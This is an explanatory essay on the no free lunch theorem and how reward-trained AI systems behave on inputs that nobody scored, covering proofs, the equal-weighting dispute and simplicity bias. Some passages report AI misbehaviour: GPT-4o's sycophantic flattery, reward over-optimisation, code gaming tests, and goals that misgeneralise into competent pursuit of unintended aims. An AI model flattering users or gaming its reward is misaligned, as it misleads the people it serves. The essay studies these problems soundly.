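# The no free lunch theorem and reward functions on new inputs

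## Rewards, training inputs and new inputs

The no free lunch theorem is a mathematical result about learning from examples. If every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods have the same average error on cases absent from their training data. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, faces a related problem. Developers train many AI systems by scoring what the systems do and adjusting them to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The scores cover a limited set of situations, and they do not alone determine what a system will do in the other situations it meets in use.

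### How training by reward works

In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, a system receives an input, such as a temperature reading, a position in a game or a typed request. Its policy, the rule that turns each input into an action or output, produces a response. A reward function, a rule that gives a number to behaviour in a situation, scores the response. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and the algorithm makes small changes to those numbers.

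*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces these methods with a focus on language models. Its simplest example is a thermostat that should hold a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. At first the thermostat's policy is close to random, so the heater goes on and off regardless of the temperature and the room swings between hot and cold. Turning the heater on when the room is cold and leaving it off when the room is warm earns more reward, so the policy learns to do this over many rounds of trial and error.

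The goal of training is to find the policy π that maximizes the average reward J(π) = E[r(x, y)]. Here x is an input from the training set, y is the policy's response to x, r is the reward function and E denotes the average. The policy's responses to inputs outside the training set don't affect J(π), however bad they are.

For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a piece of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one step of the process for ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, rates them, and updates the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Unlike the thermostat, the model has already learned to predict large amounts of text before this training begins. Lambert explains that developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, which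 grows as the model moves away from this starting point. The model's behavior on inputs without any score therefore depends a good deal on what it was like before reward training.

The number of scored inputs can be quite small. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT. Later recipes have many more stages and more data, but users of a finished model can still type anything they like.

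### Where the reward comes from

Suppose a company trains an assistant by rewarding it on coding tasks, and customers later give it other work as well. The training reward could come from a program, from people, or from a second model trained to imitate people's judgements. "The reward on an input that nobody scored" means something different in each case.

A program can score answers when success can be checked mechanically. In an example from Lambert, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number (each number in the sequence is the sum of the two before it). The checking program runs the assistant's code for n = 0, 1 and 10 and compares the results with 0, 1 and 55. The reward is 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. For a mathematics question, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with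 verifiable rewards, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes it as the standard method for the training stage that follows the initial learning from text.

With a reward of this kind, a coding task that comes with its own tests has a definite reward for every possible response, even before anyone runs the tests. A request for a letter of condolence comes with no tests. If the Fibonacci checks are run on the letter, they will crash or return 0, and that 0 doesn't measure the letter's quality. Someone would have to write a new checker. There are many ways to write one, and for a letter it might not be possible at all. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) starts from the problem that exact reference answers may be unavailable or insufficient, in which case the reward has to come from the prompt and the response alone.

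People can score nearly anything, though slowly. A programmer might read the assistant's code and rate it, or a user might press a thumbs-up button. On an input that nobody scored, the reward is then the rating a person would give if shown the response. That is often clear enough, but less so when the rating would depend on who looked, for how long, and with what information. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists outcomes that unaided people struggle to evaluate at all, including low-level machine code, a folded protein, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. The paper also says that rating every interaction is usually impractical, since a system may need weeks of continuous play to learn a single Atari game.

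The usual way round the cost of human ratings is a reward model, a reward function that is itself learned from data. In the most common design, as Lambert sets it out, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A neural network gives each response a score, r₁ and r₂, and the difference between the scores yields a predicted probability that a person would prefer response 1:

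P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the choices people made. Scores of 2 and 1 correspond to a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the first response. So do scores of 102 and 101, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

A reward model returns a number for any text, including the letter of condolence. For text unlike the comparisons that people made, that number is the network's extrapolation and may not match a person's judgement. Both the assistant and its reward model therefore receive unfamiliar inputs. Leike and colleagues consider the problem more severe for the reward model, because developers can sometimes repair a faulty policy with further training if the reward model still works, but they have nothing reliable to train against if the reward model is faulty.

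Real training runs blend these sources. The lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* calls the clean distinction between human-preference scoring and program-checked scoring a teaching device that is rare in practice. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example of how the blend can go wrong. Its training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that was holding such behaviour in check.

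That failure can occur without new inputs. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the reward can differ from what the developers want even on the prompts that were scored. Lambert uses "over-optimisation" for cases where a policy gets better at earning the score while the score diverges from the true aim. A different problem remains even when every training score is correct, because inputs outside the training set still have no scores.

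### Training inputs, new inputs and distribution shift

Training inputs are the situations in which the system's behaviour was scored during training. For the coding assistant, they are the coding tasks in its training set. New inputs are all the other situations the system meets. They include a coding task much like the old ones, a task in an obscure programming language, the letter of condolence, and a request to reorganise a customer's files. Generalisation is the way the system's behaviour on training inputs carries over to new ones, whether or not its designers wanted that result.

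The most favourable case for new inputs is when they and the training inputs are sampled independently from the same distribution. For example, a very large collection of coding tasks might contain many tasks of some kinds and few of others, and the distribution describes how often each kind occurs. The company draws each training task from this collection at random, independently of the others, and customers later draw their tasks in the same way. If the company then tests the trained assistant on 1,000 newly drawn tasks, the chance that its pass rate on them differs from its true long-run rate by more than five percentage points is under 1.4 percent, by a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality.

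In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) explain that guarantees of this type cover only average performance, on one distribution, by one measure of success. The average can hide rare failures. If one task in a thousand involves deleting customer records, an assistant that botches every such task loses only a tenth of a percentage point. The measure of success can also be incomplete. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a model whose code passes every supplied test but has a subtle bug on an untested input. In that example, the coding task was itself a training input, and the code received full marks. Similarly, code that returned nonsense for n = 7 could still pass the three Fibonacci checks and earn a reward of 1.

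Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in training and the mix that comes later. For example, the mix shifts when the coding assistant's customers start sending it letters and calendars. New inputs and distribution shift often occur together, but either can occur alone. An unseen task drawn from the same collection as the training tasks is a new input without a shift. If customers send only the hardest training tasks, the distribution has shifted even though none of the inputs are new.

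In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that researchers apply the term "distributional shift" to several different mismatches, including some that arise simply because the policy changes as it learns. They propose naming the part of the interaction that has changed: the starting situation, what the system observes, how its policy is carried out, how the surroundings respond, or how the reward arises. For the coding assistant, a software library that behaves differently after an upgrade is a change in the surroundings, while a blurred screenshot in place of clean text is a change in what it observes. An assistant that copes with one may fail at the other, so Wibowo and colleagues want anyone who claims robustness to state which changes they tested. Inputs are called "in-distribution" if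 they are consistent with the training distribution and "out-of-distribution" if they come from a different one.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The phrase "no free lunch" can refer to at least three claims about learning and reward, which require quite different evidence.

Under the no free lunch theorem, no learner is best over all problems. Its main assumptions are that every possible problem has equal weight and that errors count only on inputs absent from the training data. The theorem concerns learning methods in general, and rewards do not appear in its statement.

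Reward on training inputs does not fix behaviour on other inputs. This is a logical point and needs no averaging over problems. Two versions of a coding assistant could write identical code for every training task but behave differently when asked to tidy a customer's files, with one archiving the old documents and the other deleting them. If no training task involved such files, both versions would receive the same training reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how, in general, two settings of a network's adjustable numbers can both do well on the training data and differ on the test data. Which setting training produces depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the training data equally well.

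The strongest claim is that behaviour on new inputs will probably be bad. This is a prediction about real systems, and researchers dispute it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) defend a version of it for future systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks. They argue that if developers train such systems on human feedback as they do today, the systems will likely come to plan towards goals their designers did not intend, and will pursue those goals in situations beyond the training data. They worry that these systems will pursue the wrong goals competently, which they distinguish from systems being incompetent on unfamiliar inputs.

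Leike and colleagues thought alignment might get easier as systems become broadly capable, because broad capability may require concepts, such as fairness and cooperation, that are close to what people want to convey. They also saw a risk that a system without human inductive biases could solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways. Lambert reports that, with program-checked rewards, improvement on the training questions carries over to new questions and to some entirely new domains. This is evidence that skill generalises, but it does less to settle the dispute over goals, since a system that competently pursued the wrong goal would show the same gains.

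## What the no free lunch theorem says and how it is proved

The no free lunch theorem descends from the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in 1739–40. Hume argued that however often two things have gone together, we have no reason to infer anything about cases we haven't yet experienced. We can suppose without contradiction that the sun won't rise tomorrow, so logic alone can't show that it will. Past experience can't show it either, because relying on experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, which makes the argument circular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, liken the theorem to the first half of this argument, the part about logic. The theorem limits what mathematics alone can prove about a learning method, and it has no counterpart to Hume's point about circularity.

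Computer scientists encountered the question while studying programs that learn from examples. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a reference website run by Martin Sewell, credits Mitchell (1980), Schaffer (1994) and Wolpert (1996) with showing, with increasing rigor, that learning without any bias is futile. David Wolpert had an early version of the theorem in 1992. Cullen Schaffer, citing Wolpert, published a version in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance". The best-known statement is in Wolpert's 1996 paper, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Wolpert attributes the phrase "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler.

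### Three days of predictions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald introduce the theorem with an example about oatmeal. Someone eats oatmeal every morning, and it turns out either tasty (T) or not (N). Before each breakfast, a learner predicts which it will be, using only the results of the previous mornings. Over three days there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN.

A learner in this setting is a complete rule for making predictions. It needs an answer for seven situations: the first morning, when there are no data; the second morning, after T or N; and the third morning, after TT, TN, NT or NN. Each situation has two possible answers, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners. The theorem covers all of them, both sensible and perverse.

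The table gives the number of wrong predictions, out of three, for three of the 128 learners. The second and third both predict T on the first morning.

| History | Always predict T | Repeat yesterday's result | Reverse yesterday's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

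Every column has one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, in a different order. The other 125 learners have the same spread, because for any learner, exactly one history produces each pattern of successes and failures. For the pattern right, wrong, right, the first day's result has to match the learner's first prediction. That result determines the second prediction, which the second day's result has to contradict. The first two results determine the third prediction, which the third day's result has to match. Each of the eight patterns therefore occurs once among the eight histories. One pattern contains no mistakes, three contain one, three contain two, and one contains three.

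If each history has probability 1/8, the expected error rate of every learner is therefore

(0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2.

Guessing at random would do as well. Answering with a probability instead of a definite prediction doesn't help either. Suppose the learner's error is the gap between the probability it gives to T and the outcome, counted as 1 for T and 0 for N. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that a more cautious learner then does very well on fewer histories and very badly on fewer, but its average error is still 1/2.

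### Eight inputs, six of them seen

Machine learning more often deals with classification, where the learner predicts a label from an input's features. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's second example, a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which gives eight kinds of bowl. They assume that these features completely determine the taste, so each kind has one true label, T or N. A target function gives the true label for each of the eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions.

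The learner receives six of the eight kinds of bowl with their true labels and has to label the other two. If all six are N, only four of the 256 targets fit the data, one for each possible labelling of the two unseen kinds (NN, NT, TN and TT).

Most people would continue the pattern and predict NN. The error rate of that prediction on the two unseen bowls is 0 if the true labels are NN, 1/2 if they are NT or TN, and 1 if they are TT, for an average of 1/2. A learner that predicts NT has error rates of 1/2, 0, 1 and 1/2 on NN, NT, TN and TT, which also average 1/2. The other two predictions have the same average. The training data rule out 252 targets, and the remaining four include each possible labeling of the unseen bowls exactly once, so every prediction has the same average error.

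The same result holds if the six labels are not all N. There are 64 ways to label the six training inputs, and each leaves four possible targets, over which any prediction has an average error of 1/2. The average over all 256 targets is therefore also 1/2.

### The theorem and its proof

For the general statement, let X be a finite set of inputs and let the target f give each input the label 0 or 1. The training set S contains some of the inputs, but not all, with their true labels. A learner A is any rule that turns a training set into a predictor h = A(S), which assigns a label to every input in X. The off-training-set error of h is the share of inputs outside S that h labels wrongly. The no free lunch theorem is then:

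average over all targets f of the off-training-set error of A(S) = 1/2, for every learner A.

The proof has four steps.

1. Fix the training inputs and one way of labelling them. Many targets are compatible with these labels. The learner receives the same data whichever of them is true, so it produces the same predictor h in every case.
2. Pick one unseen input x. Sort the compatible targets into pairs, so that the two members of a pair agree on every input except x. Whatever h predicts at x, it is right for one member of each pair and wrong for the other. It is therefore wrong at x for exactly half of the compatible targets.
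3. The same holds for every other unseen input. The off-training-set error is an average over the unseen inputs, so its average over the compatible targets is also 1/2.
4. Every other labelling of the training inputs gives 1/2 by the same argument, so the average over all targets is 1/2. If chance decides which inputs end up in the training set, each possible draw gives 1/2, and so does the average over draws.

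In the oatmeal example, with x as the first unseen bowl, the pairs in step 2 are NN with TN and NT with TT. Step 2 is nearly the whole proof, and it also shows that the result holds for each individual training set, without averaging over the training sets a learner might have received.

A learner that flips coins also has an average error of 1/2, because it is a random mixture of fixed learners that each have that average error. With k possible labels instead of two, step 2 uses groups of k targets instead of pairs, and the average error becomes 1 − 1/k. The argument also applies if T and N stand for responses that deserve a reward and responses that don't.

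Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a version for noisy labels, where the same kind of bowl is tasty only on some days. Each input then has its own probability of being tasty, and under equal weighting every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely for that probability. The average error is again 1/2. In this version the inputs can come from any distribution, provided that the training and test inputs come from the same one. The theorem therefore applies even in the favourable case without distribution shift, such as when a company tests its coding assistant on new tasks from the collection that supplied the training tasks.

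### What the proof assumes

The most conspicuous assumption is that all targets have equal weight. Critics object that this describes a world in which learning is impossible from the start. The proof requires a slightly weaker condition, that each unseen label is equally likely to be N or T once the training labels are known. Suppose that only targets with an even number of T's can occur, and that these 128 are equally likely. After six labels, two targets remain. If the six contain an even number of T's, the last two labels are NN or TT, and any prediction has an average error of 1/2. With seven labels, however, a learner that uses the rule can work out the eighth for certain. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the equality also holds for a class of unequal weightings, but only those that preserve a certain symmetry.

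The theorem also counts errors only on unseen inputs. If the six training bowls counted too, a learner that memorised their labels would have an average error of 1/8 over all eight bowls, while one that got all six wrong would have 7/8. Wolpert leaves out the training inputs because people usually don't want to measure how well a learner reproduces its training set. The choice is less obvious when labels are noisy, because the learner must then estimate the probability of each label even for inputs it has seen. The choice hardly matters when the input space is large. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 yes/no features, all combinations equally common, and fewer than a million training examples, the expected errors on all inputs and on unseen inputs differ by less than about one in a million.

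The result also depends on how mistakes are counted. The proof uses zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In a 1995 working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, Wolpert showed that other measures, such as squared error, do allow distinctions between learners. For example, suppose the true label is 0 or 1 with equal weight, and the learner can answer with any number from 0 to 1. Under squared error, an answer of 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2, while an answer of 1/2 always has a loss of 1/4. A learner that always answers 1/2 therefore does best, but its advantage comes entirely from hedging and doesn't depend on the training data. Wolpert found that even with such measures a learner is equivalent, on average, to a "randomized" version of itself.

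Step 1 also assumes that the target affects the learner only through the training data. If a programmer who knows something about oatmeal builds that knowledge into the learner, the theorem still applies, because the resulting program is one of the possible learners. It still averages 1/2 over all targets, though it may do much better than 1/2 on the actual target.

### Performance as a match between learner and world

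Wolpert has a formula that covers unequal weights too, and the no free lunch theorem follows from it as a special case. In Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, the formula gives the probability of each possible level of error. For the average error, given training data d, it comes to

expected error = Σ P(h | d) × P(f | d) × err(h, f),

where the sum runs over all predictors h and all targets f. P(h | d) is the probability that the learner produces h from the data, and it describes the learner completely. P(f | d) is the probability that f is the true target given the same data, and it describes the world. The last factor is the off-training-set error of h when f is true.

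A learner that predicts NN for the two unseen bowls has errors of 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1 on the targets NN, NT, TN and TT. Suppose that, after six bowls labelled N, the true probabilities of these targets are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The learner's expected error, the sum of each error times its probability, is then 0.2. A learner that predicts TT has the same errors in reverse order, so its expected error is 0.8. If the four targets are equally likely, both learners have an expected error of 0.5.

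The formula is named after the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The inner product measures how much two vectors point in the same direction, so Wolpert describes a successful learner as "aligned" with the distribution of problems it meets. This sense of "aligned" is unrelated to AI alignment. The match is symmetric only if the loss function gives the same penalty when the prediction and the truth are swapped.

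When every target has the same weight, all learners get the same total. A learner that does better than average on one group of targets must do correspondingly worse on the rest. Wolpert uses equal weights as a tool for comparing learners, not as a description of the real world. On this view, the theorem is mainly useful for thinking about worlds where the weights are unequal.

Wolpert argues that pointing out the unequal weights of the real world isn't enough to dispose of the theorem, because unequal weights could favour either of two learners. In the oatmeal example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 would be just as unequal as the ones above, but the learner that predicts TT would win. The working paper states the general result for zero-one loss. Loosely speaking, as many priors favour learner A over learner B as favour B over A, so defending a learner requires arguing for weights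 that suit it.

### Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation

Wolpert's best-known illustration concerns cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. A researcher sets aside part of the training data, trains each candidate method on the rest, and checks how well it predicts the part set aside. The researcher repeats this with different parts set aside, then picks the method with the fewest errors and trains it on all the data.

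Suppose two scientists choose from the same fixed list of candidate methods. Scientist A uses cross-validation. Scientist B uses "anti-cross-validation", which runs the same checks but picks the method with the *most* errors. Each scientist is following a fixed rule that turns training data into predictions, so each counts as a learner in the theorem's sense. Averaged over all targets, their off-training-set errors are therefore equal.

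The oatmeal example is small enough to check this by hand. Suppose the two candidates are "always predict N" and "always predict T", and all six training bowls are N. Scientist A uses cross-validation and picks the first candidate, which gets every held-out bowl right. Scientist B uses anti-cross-validation and picks the second. If the last two bowls are NN, A makes no mistakes and B makes two. If they are TT, A makes two and B makes none. On the two mixed targets they tie. Wolpert remarks that targets on which B wins are difficult to produce in practice, although the target ending in TT is one in this small example.

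As many targets favour B as favour A only if wins by larger margins count for more. A might win narrowly on many targets while B wins heavily on a few. Wolpert speculates that such head-to-head differences could one day give a reason to prefer cross-validation, which the averages can't.

Like scientist A, researchers often prefer the theory that better predicts results obtained after it was proposed, and competitions between learning methods use hidden test data for the same purpose. Wolpert concludes that this habit is a bet on some kinds of target over others. Scientists argue about most such bets, for example whether to favour smooth functions or simple hypotheses. According to Wolpert, nobody argues about this one or has managed to write it down as an explicit prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the suggestion that cross-validation is therefore no more justified than its opposite.

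### The worst-case version

Many textbooks present a different theorem under the same name. It involves no average over problems in its statement. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, formulate it for learners that assign one of two labels. Let the number of training examples, m, be less than half the number of possible inputs. Then for every learner there is a distribution of labelled inputs with two properties:

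- some predictor makes no errors on it at all;
- with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the training examples, the learner's error is at least 1/8.

The error here is the probability of mislabelling a newly drawn input, which may also be in the training set. The first property matters because it rules out problems that no learner could solve. A learner that always outputs the perfect predictor, whatever the data, would succeed on this problem. So would one that picks the best-fitting predictor from a short list containing the perfect one, given enough examples for the length of the list.

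The proof reuses the pairing argument. Choose 2m of the inputs, make them equally likely, and give all the others probability zero. There are 2²ᵐ ways to label the chosen inputs. The learner receives m examples, possibly with repeats, so at least m of the 2m inputs remain unseen. The learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average over all the labellings. Since these make up at least half of the total, its average error over all 2m inputs is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore give the learner an expected error of 1/4 or more, and that labelling is the problem on which it fails.

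An expected error of 1/4 implies that the learner's error is at least 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7, as the theorem states. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so if the learner's error reached 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, its expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, which contradicts the previous step. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the textbook's theorem, which means that a computer checks the reasoning.

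The numbers 1/7 and 1/8 come from assuming that the input space is only a little more than twice the size of the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include an exercise to show that if there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, some problem gives the learner an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). For k = 100 that is 0.495, hardly better than guessing. They also show that if the input space is infinite and every labelling is possible, no fixed number of examples can guarantee a low error with high confidence.

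The two theorems have nearly the same proof, according to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, but they support different conclusions. The averaged theorem shows that all learners perform equally well on average, but it has to assume how much weight each problem has. The worst-case theorem needs no weights, but it shows only that every learner has *some* problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. That problem can differ from learner to learner, and it may never come up in practice. The worst-case theorem therefore allows one learner to be better than another on nearly every problem that anyone cares about.

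Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results of the averaged kind "measure-relative" and those of the worst-case kind "absolute". Belot studies learners that try to predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that for any such learner there is a sequence it gets wrong every time, because each digit is the opposite of what the learner predicts. But a second learner could run the first one, reverse its answers, and predict the whole sequence perfectly. Putnam also argued that for any learner one can build another that learns everything the first can and more. In this setting, then, some learners are strictly better than others, but none is best. The averaged theorem says that all learners are equal on average, so the absolute results can't be just a weaker version of it.

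### The theorem for search

The most cited no free lunch theorem, from Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), is about search rather than prediction. The task is to find a high or low value of a function f by trying inputs one at a time. A search algorithm picks each new input based on the inputs it has already tried and the values it found there. It may not repeat an input, which corresponds to the rule that learners score only on unseen inputs. Let d be the sequence of values found in the first m tries. With finitely many inputs and values, the theorem is that Σ P(d | f, m, a), summed over all possible functions f, is the same for every search algorithm a. The reason resembles step 2 of the earlier proof. If all functions have equal weight, every value is equally likely at an untried input, whichever input the algorithm picks next. Any measure of success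 that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for all algorithms. For example, when the goal is to find a maximum, an algorithm that moves towards higher values does no better, averaged over all functions, than one that moves towards lower values or one that picks inputs at random.

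## Why learning works despite the theorem

In practice, some learning methods predict unseen cases far better than coin-flipping. This is compatible with the no free lunch theorem because the problems people care about are not an even sample of all possible problems, and successful methods have an inductive bias that suits them.

### What a bias does

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one generalisation over another when both fit the training examples. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) credits the computer scientist Tom Mitchell with proving in 1980 that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorise its examples.

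Suppose a learner must predict which of the eight kinds of oatmeal bowl (hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not) are tasty, and it considers only rules that use at most one feature. There are eight such rules: every bowl is tasty, no bowl is tasty, and two rules for each feature (for temperature, "only hot bowls are tasty" and "only cold bowls are tasty"). The learner tastes two bowls, both bright and not reeking. The cold one is not tasty and the hot one is. The only rule that fits is "only hot bowls are tasty", so the learner uses it to label the other six bowls. If taste depends on temperature alone, all six labels are right. A learner that considers every possible rule still has 2⁶ = 64 that fit and no reason to choose among them.

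The same bias does harm if it doesn't suit the target. Suppose a bowl is tasty when it has an odd number of the features hot, dull and reeking. The two tasted bowls have the same labels as before, so the learner makes the same six predictions and gets four wrong. Over all 64 targets, the learner's average error is 1/2, as the theorem requires.

A fixed list of rules is a hard bias, because the learner can never find a target that isn't on the list. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) recommends soft biases, which allow every target but prefer some to others. For example, the oatmeal learner could give each of the eight simple rules 31 times as much weight as each of the other 248 targets. After the first two bowls, the temperature rule has about a third of the remaining weight. If it keeps fitting, its share rises to 67 percent after four bowls and 91 percent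 after six. If a bowl contradicts it, the learner can turn to other targets that still fit.

Wilson demonstrated the idea with curve fitting. A polynomial of degree 15 is flexible enough to fit noise, so it tends to predict badly when fitted to only a few data points. Wilson added a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, so that the curve uses high-degree terms only when lower-degree ones fit badly. On three test problems, the penalised curve did at least as well as unpenalised curves of degree 2 and degree 15, whatever the amount of data.

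### The dispute over equal weighting

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorem's equal weights amount to assuming that learning is impossible, since the seen labels then carry no information about the unseen ones. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. Under equal weighting, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

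The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues that people who adopt equal weights are certain in advance that the world is irregular, and so are not neutral about it. For endless sequences of two outcomes, equal weighting implies with probability 1 that both outcomes are equally common in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

Wolpert accepts that the real world's weights are unequal, but argues that this alone doesn't show which learner to use. Averaging over all possible weightings makes all learners equal again, so equal weights look like the average case rather than a strange exception.

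Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this second average only moves the problem up a level, because it weights every weighting equally without justification. They put the burden of proof on Wolpert. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to learning problems at all. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, they need justifying, and philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped regarding equal weights as objectively neutral. If they are physical chances, someone has to explain what they are chances of.

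Both sides accept the mathematics and disagree largely about who has the burden of proof. Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right that nobody has to accept equal weights. But Wolpert's practical point still holds, because rejecting equal weights doesn't tell us which weights to use instead.

### Algorithms that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's second reply is that the theorem treats a learner as a fixed rule that turns data into predictions, while many standard algorithms also need a model as input. A model is a set of candidate rules or a prior over them. The user supplies the bias by supplying the model.

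The simplest such algorithm is empirical risk minimisation. It takes a list of rules and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training examples. If the list contains |F| rules and there are n examples, then

expected error of the chosen rule ≤ error of the best rule on the list + √(ln |F| / 2n).

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, the last term is under 0.03. The guarantee holds for any distribution, as long as the training examples and the later cases are independent draws from it. Under the same condition, an algorithm that picks the rule with the *most* training errors is guaranteed to end up close to the worst rule on the list. Similarly, cross-validation approaches the best of the candidate learning methods, while anti-cross-validation approaches the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the standard procedures have a justification relative to the model.

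This is consistent with the theorem. If all targets are equally likely and there are very many inputs, every rule on a list of moderate length is almost certain to be wrong about half the time. The best and worst rules then have nearly the same error, so it hardly matters which one an algorithm finds.

A model-relative guarantee is useful only if the model contains a rule that predicts well. When tasty bowls are those with an odd number of features, each of the eight simple rules is wrong on exactly half of all bowls. Empirical risk minimisation will still find one of the best rules on the list, but that rule will do no better than guessing. Someone has to justify the choice of list, usually from past experience, and that justification relies on further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads back to Hume's problem. They also note that method and model are hard to separate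 in deep learning. A large neural network can represent almost any rule, so the list excludes very little, and the bias has to come from something other than the list.

### Simplicity as a general bias

A preference for simple rules is one candidate for a bias that works on many kinds of problem. The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A very short program can produce a string of a million 1s, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about a million bits long.

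In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a method of prediction. The method discards programs that contradict the observations, gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, and predicts by a weighted vote. A program ten bits shorter than another has about 1,000 times its weight. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) describe the method as combining two old principles, Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence and Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. They argue that it essentially solves the problem of formalising induction. No computer can calculate the weights exactly, so any practical version is an approximation.

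Lattimore and Hutter apply Solomonoff's prior to the setting of the no free lunch theorem. They prove that under this prior some learner has an average error below 1/2, if the input space is large enough and only a fixed number of inputs remain unseen. Their proof uses the case where every training label is 1. The target "always 1" is so simple that its weight stays above a fixed level as the input space grows, while the weight of each other target that fits the data shrinks towards zero. A learner can therefore beat chance by predicting 1 in this case, and it can do no worse than chance in the others. They call the result extremely weak, since the improvement over chance may be tiny.

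Their main result concerns a learner that picks the simplest target that fits its data. If the training inputs are a small random share of a large, simply described input space, the learner's error rate on the remaining inputs is at most roughly 2K/m, where K is the complexity of the true target in bits and m is the number of training examples. For a target of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, this bound is about 2 percent.

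The result depends on a broad choice of training inputs. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the inputs are the 16 binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the true label of each is its first digit. Suppose the learner sees only the first eight strings. All their labels are 0, so the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on every one of the other eight. If coin tosses decide which strings the learner sees, it will very likely find the true rule. (Strictly, this needs a larger input space, because the complexity of very short strings depends heavily on the programming language.)

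Wolpert replies that this work doesn't refute the theorem, because it assumes a prior that favours short programs, and learners perform differently under that prior. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that simplicity is still a bias, but they consider it a universal one because it doesn't favour any one kind of structured problem. The remaining empirical question is whether real problems and real learners favour simplicity to a similar degree.

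### Evidence from neural networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on a problem small enough to analyse in detail. They trained networks on functions that turn seven binary digits into a 0 or 1, using 64 of the 128 possible inputs for training and the other 64 for testing. For any such training set, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test inputs.

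The networks did much better on simple targets. Mingard and colleagues tested whether simplicity bias was the reason by varying the spread of the networks' random starting weights. A wider spread weakens the bias without changing the architecture. The networks with weaker bias generalised significantly worse on simple targets, and all the networks did poorly on very complex ones.

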